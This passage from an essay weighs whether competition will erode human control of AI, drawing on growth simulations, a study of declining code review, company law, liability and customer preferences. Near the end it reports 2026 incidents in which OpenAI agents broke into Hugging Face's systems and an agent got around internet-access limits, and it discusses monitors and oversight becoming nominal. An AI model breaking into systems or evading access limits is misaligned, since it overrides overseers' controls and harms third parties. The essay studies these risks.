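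A minority of simulations with explosive growth raise these averages. The median difference in growth is 2.6 percentage points. If Agent World grew at its median rate of 4.6% and Tool World at its median rate of 2.0%, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.7 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. Tool World grew faster in 2% of the simulations.

Sytsma assumes that people have solved the safety problems of autonomous AI, that the transition causes no disruption, and that an agent is at least as productive as an average worker. He therefore presents his model's results as an upper bound on the benefits. He also estimates that safety or other advantages worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP would justify staying with tools until 2045.

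Even if the model is right, the 3.8 points come from letting AI work without people, which is different from letting it choose the goals. A country could have most of Agent World's growth while people still decided what the agents should produce, as long as those decisions didn't hold up the work. The finding that growth rises dramatically only when agents make up at least 90% of researchers does suggest strong pressure to remove people from the work itself. A country that kept people in half of its research jobs would give up most of the gain.

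### Human review at one software company

Software companies provide some of the best data on how human approval changes when AI speeds up work. Developers submit changes to a program as pull requests, which a colleague traditionally reviews before the changes take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set developers the goal of using AI to double their completed pull requests within a year.

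| Measure | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level by April 2026. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

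The total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Given the shares in the table, reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests, only slightly more than the growth in their numbers. Each reviewer was therefore giving about as much careful attention as before, but there was far more code to review, and the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were as likely to get a human review as others by the same developer in the same month, which suggests that reviewers were short of time rather than especially trusting of AI.

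The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Much of the earlier human review may therefore have been unnecessary, as the competition argument predicts. But not every defect leads to a reversal, and it could take years for problems to appear because people don't understand the code.

When approval couldn't keep up with production, the company let approval shrink, which matches the argument's prediction. But the pressure came from an executive's target rather than a competitor, and the company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use. People still chose the target and decided to route changes through AI reviewers, so the study is evidence about routine approval but not about who sets a company's direction.

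Public software projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. The review rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", a group with strong signs of automation. AI does not fully explain that low rate, because it was only about 50% before agents came into use.

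A few companies have abolished human code review on purpose. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction at the software company StrongDM that people must not review code. Developers surveyed for the paper reported that AI had increased their reviewing work, which can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI reviewers had no less difficulty keeping up.

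### Owners, directors and liability

Shareholders can replace an AI manager more easily than a human one, because the AI has no employment contract and another supplier's model might take over the same day. Andon Labs kept the power to replace the agents that ran its shops. Competition between AI suppliers could also help shareholders, because a supplier whose model ignored their wishes would lose customers.

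Owners who can replace an AI manager have a real choice if they can also judge its results, find an alternative that behaves differently, and act before the damage spreads. A shopkeeper who checks the accounts every week may be able to do all of this. It is harder for a pension fund with shares in 2,000 companies, which mostly sees reported profits. Christiano worries that AI could raise these profits without giving owners what they want. Owners could pay for a second AI system to audit the first, but they would then have to trust the auditor.

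Company law keeps people formally in charge. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every director to be human, and a British company must have at least one human director. British directors also have a duty to exercise independent judgment. But Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and experts. A board that spends five minutes on an officer's summary of an AI system's plan might satisfy the law without influencing the plan.

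The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law could allow software to control a limited liability company with no human members. Since 2021, Wyoming has let programs that run on a blockchain manage certain companies.

Liability gives companies a better reason to keep real checks. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

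Liability can give a company reason to have people review an AI's plans. If a $100,000 review catches a ruinous plan once in 1,000 cases, it pays for itself only when that plan would cost the company more than $100 million. In the factory example, losing the $50 million factory is not enough, but compensation for injured neighbours could raise the total above that level. Liability has this effect only if reviewers can find the mistakes. If they can't, the company may buy insurance and let the AI decide.

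### Customers who prefer people

Some customers want a person even when a machine could do the job. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), offered students a free assessment of their stress. 40% signed up when they expected a doctor to do it, compared with 26% when they expected a computer. Similar preferences might preserve many jobs in nursing, teaching and entertainment.

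Customers' preference for human workers does more to keep people doing the work than to keep them directing it. At Andon Labs' Stockholm café, people serve the coffee but work for an AI manager. Customers who want a human barista get one whether the manager is a person or an AI. Their preference still helps people keep earning wages, which give them some influence over what the economy produces.

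Customers would protect human direction only if they cared who made the decisions and could find out. A patient can ask whether a doctor chose the treatment, but can't easily learn how closely the doctor followed an AI system's recommendation. Someone buying bread can see who serves it but not who set the price or chose the flour supplier. Companies run by people could label their goods, as organic food producers do, if enough buyers would pay extra for them.

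### People as controllers and managers

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They reject the premise that human control has more drawbacks than benefits, and expect controlling AI to become a large part of human work, much as industrial workers moved from lifting by hand to operating machines. In their view, people can control AI systems without approving every action, by auditing them, restricting what they may access, monitoring them for unusual behaviour and building in automatic shut-offs.

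Setting limits in advance is a strong reply to the claim that speed makes human control impossible. A trading firm can't approve each order, but it can limit how much its program may lose in a day. Such a limit preserves real choice if people set it themselves and can tell when it is wrong. Their control exists in name only if AI systems propose the limits, watch for violations and write the only reports that people read. This is already partly true of Anthropic's research agents, since automated monitors do most of the checking.

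AI errors will also give a company a financial reason to keep people in control, but only while the errors are common and the company pays for them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the market won't be enough on its own and want regulation to strengthen human control. The record of driverless taxis supports their view so far, since Cruise lost its permits after an accident while Waymo, which expanded more cautiously, kept growing.

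Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, argues that people will move into management. A programmer would direct a team of coding agents, and a writer would become more like an editor. Since AI would make it easier to run a company, many more people could start one. Far more people might therefore direct economic activity than do today, even if AI performed most of it.

Crawford's argument is most convincing while AI is better at carrying out work than at deciding what is worth doing. It gives less reason to expect people to stay in management if AI becomes better at deciding too, which is where Critch's story begins. Crawford suggests that people might then live off what they own instead of working. An owner could still direct a business by choosing its aims and rejecting plans that conflict with them. But an owner who tells an agent to "earn me an income" and never looks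 at how it does so is no longer directing the business.

AI companies showed in 2026 that they could still stop work when their agents misbehaved, despite intense competition. During a July test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

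These pauses are good evidence that competition doesn't always override human decisions, at least for a few weeks after an obvious failure. They are weaker evidence about a gradual loss of control, in which managers approve a few more proposals unread each month and no single event gives them a reason to stop.
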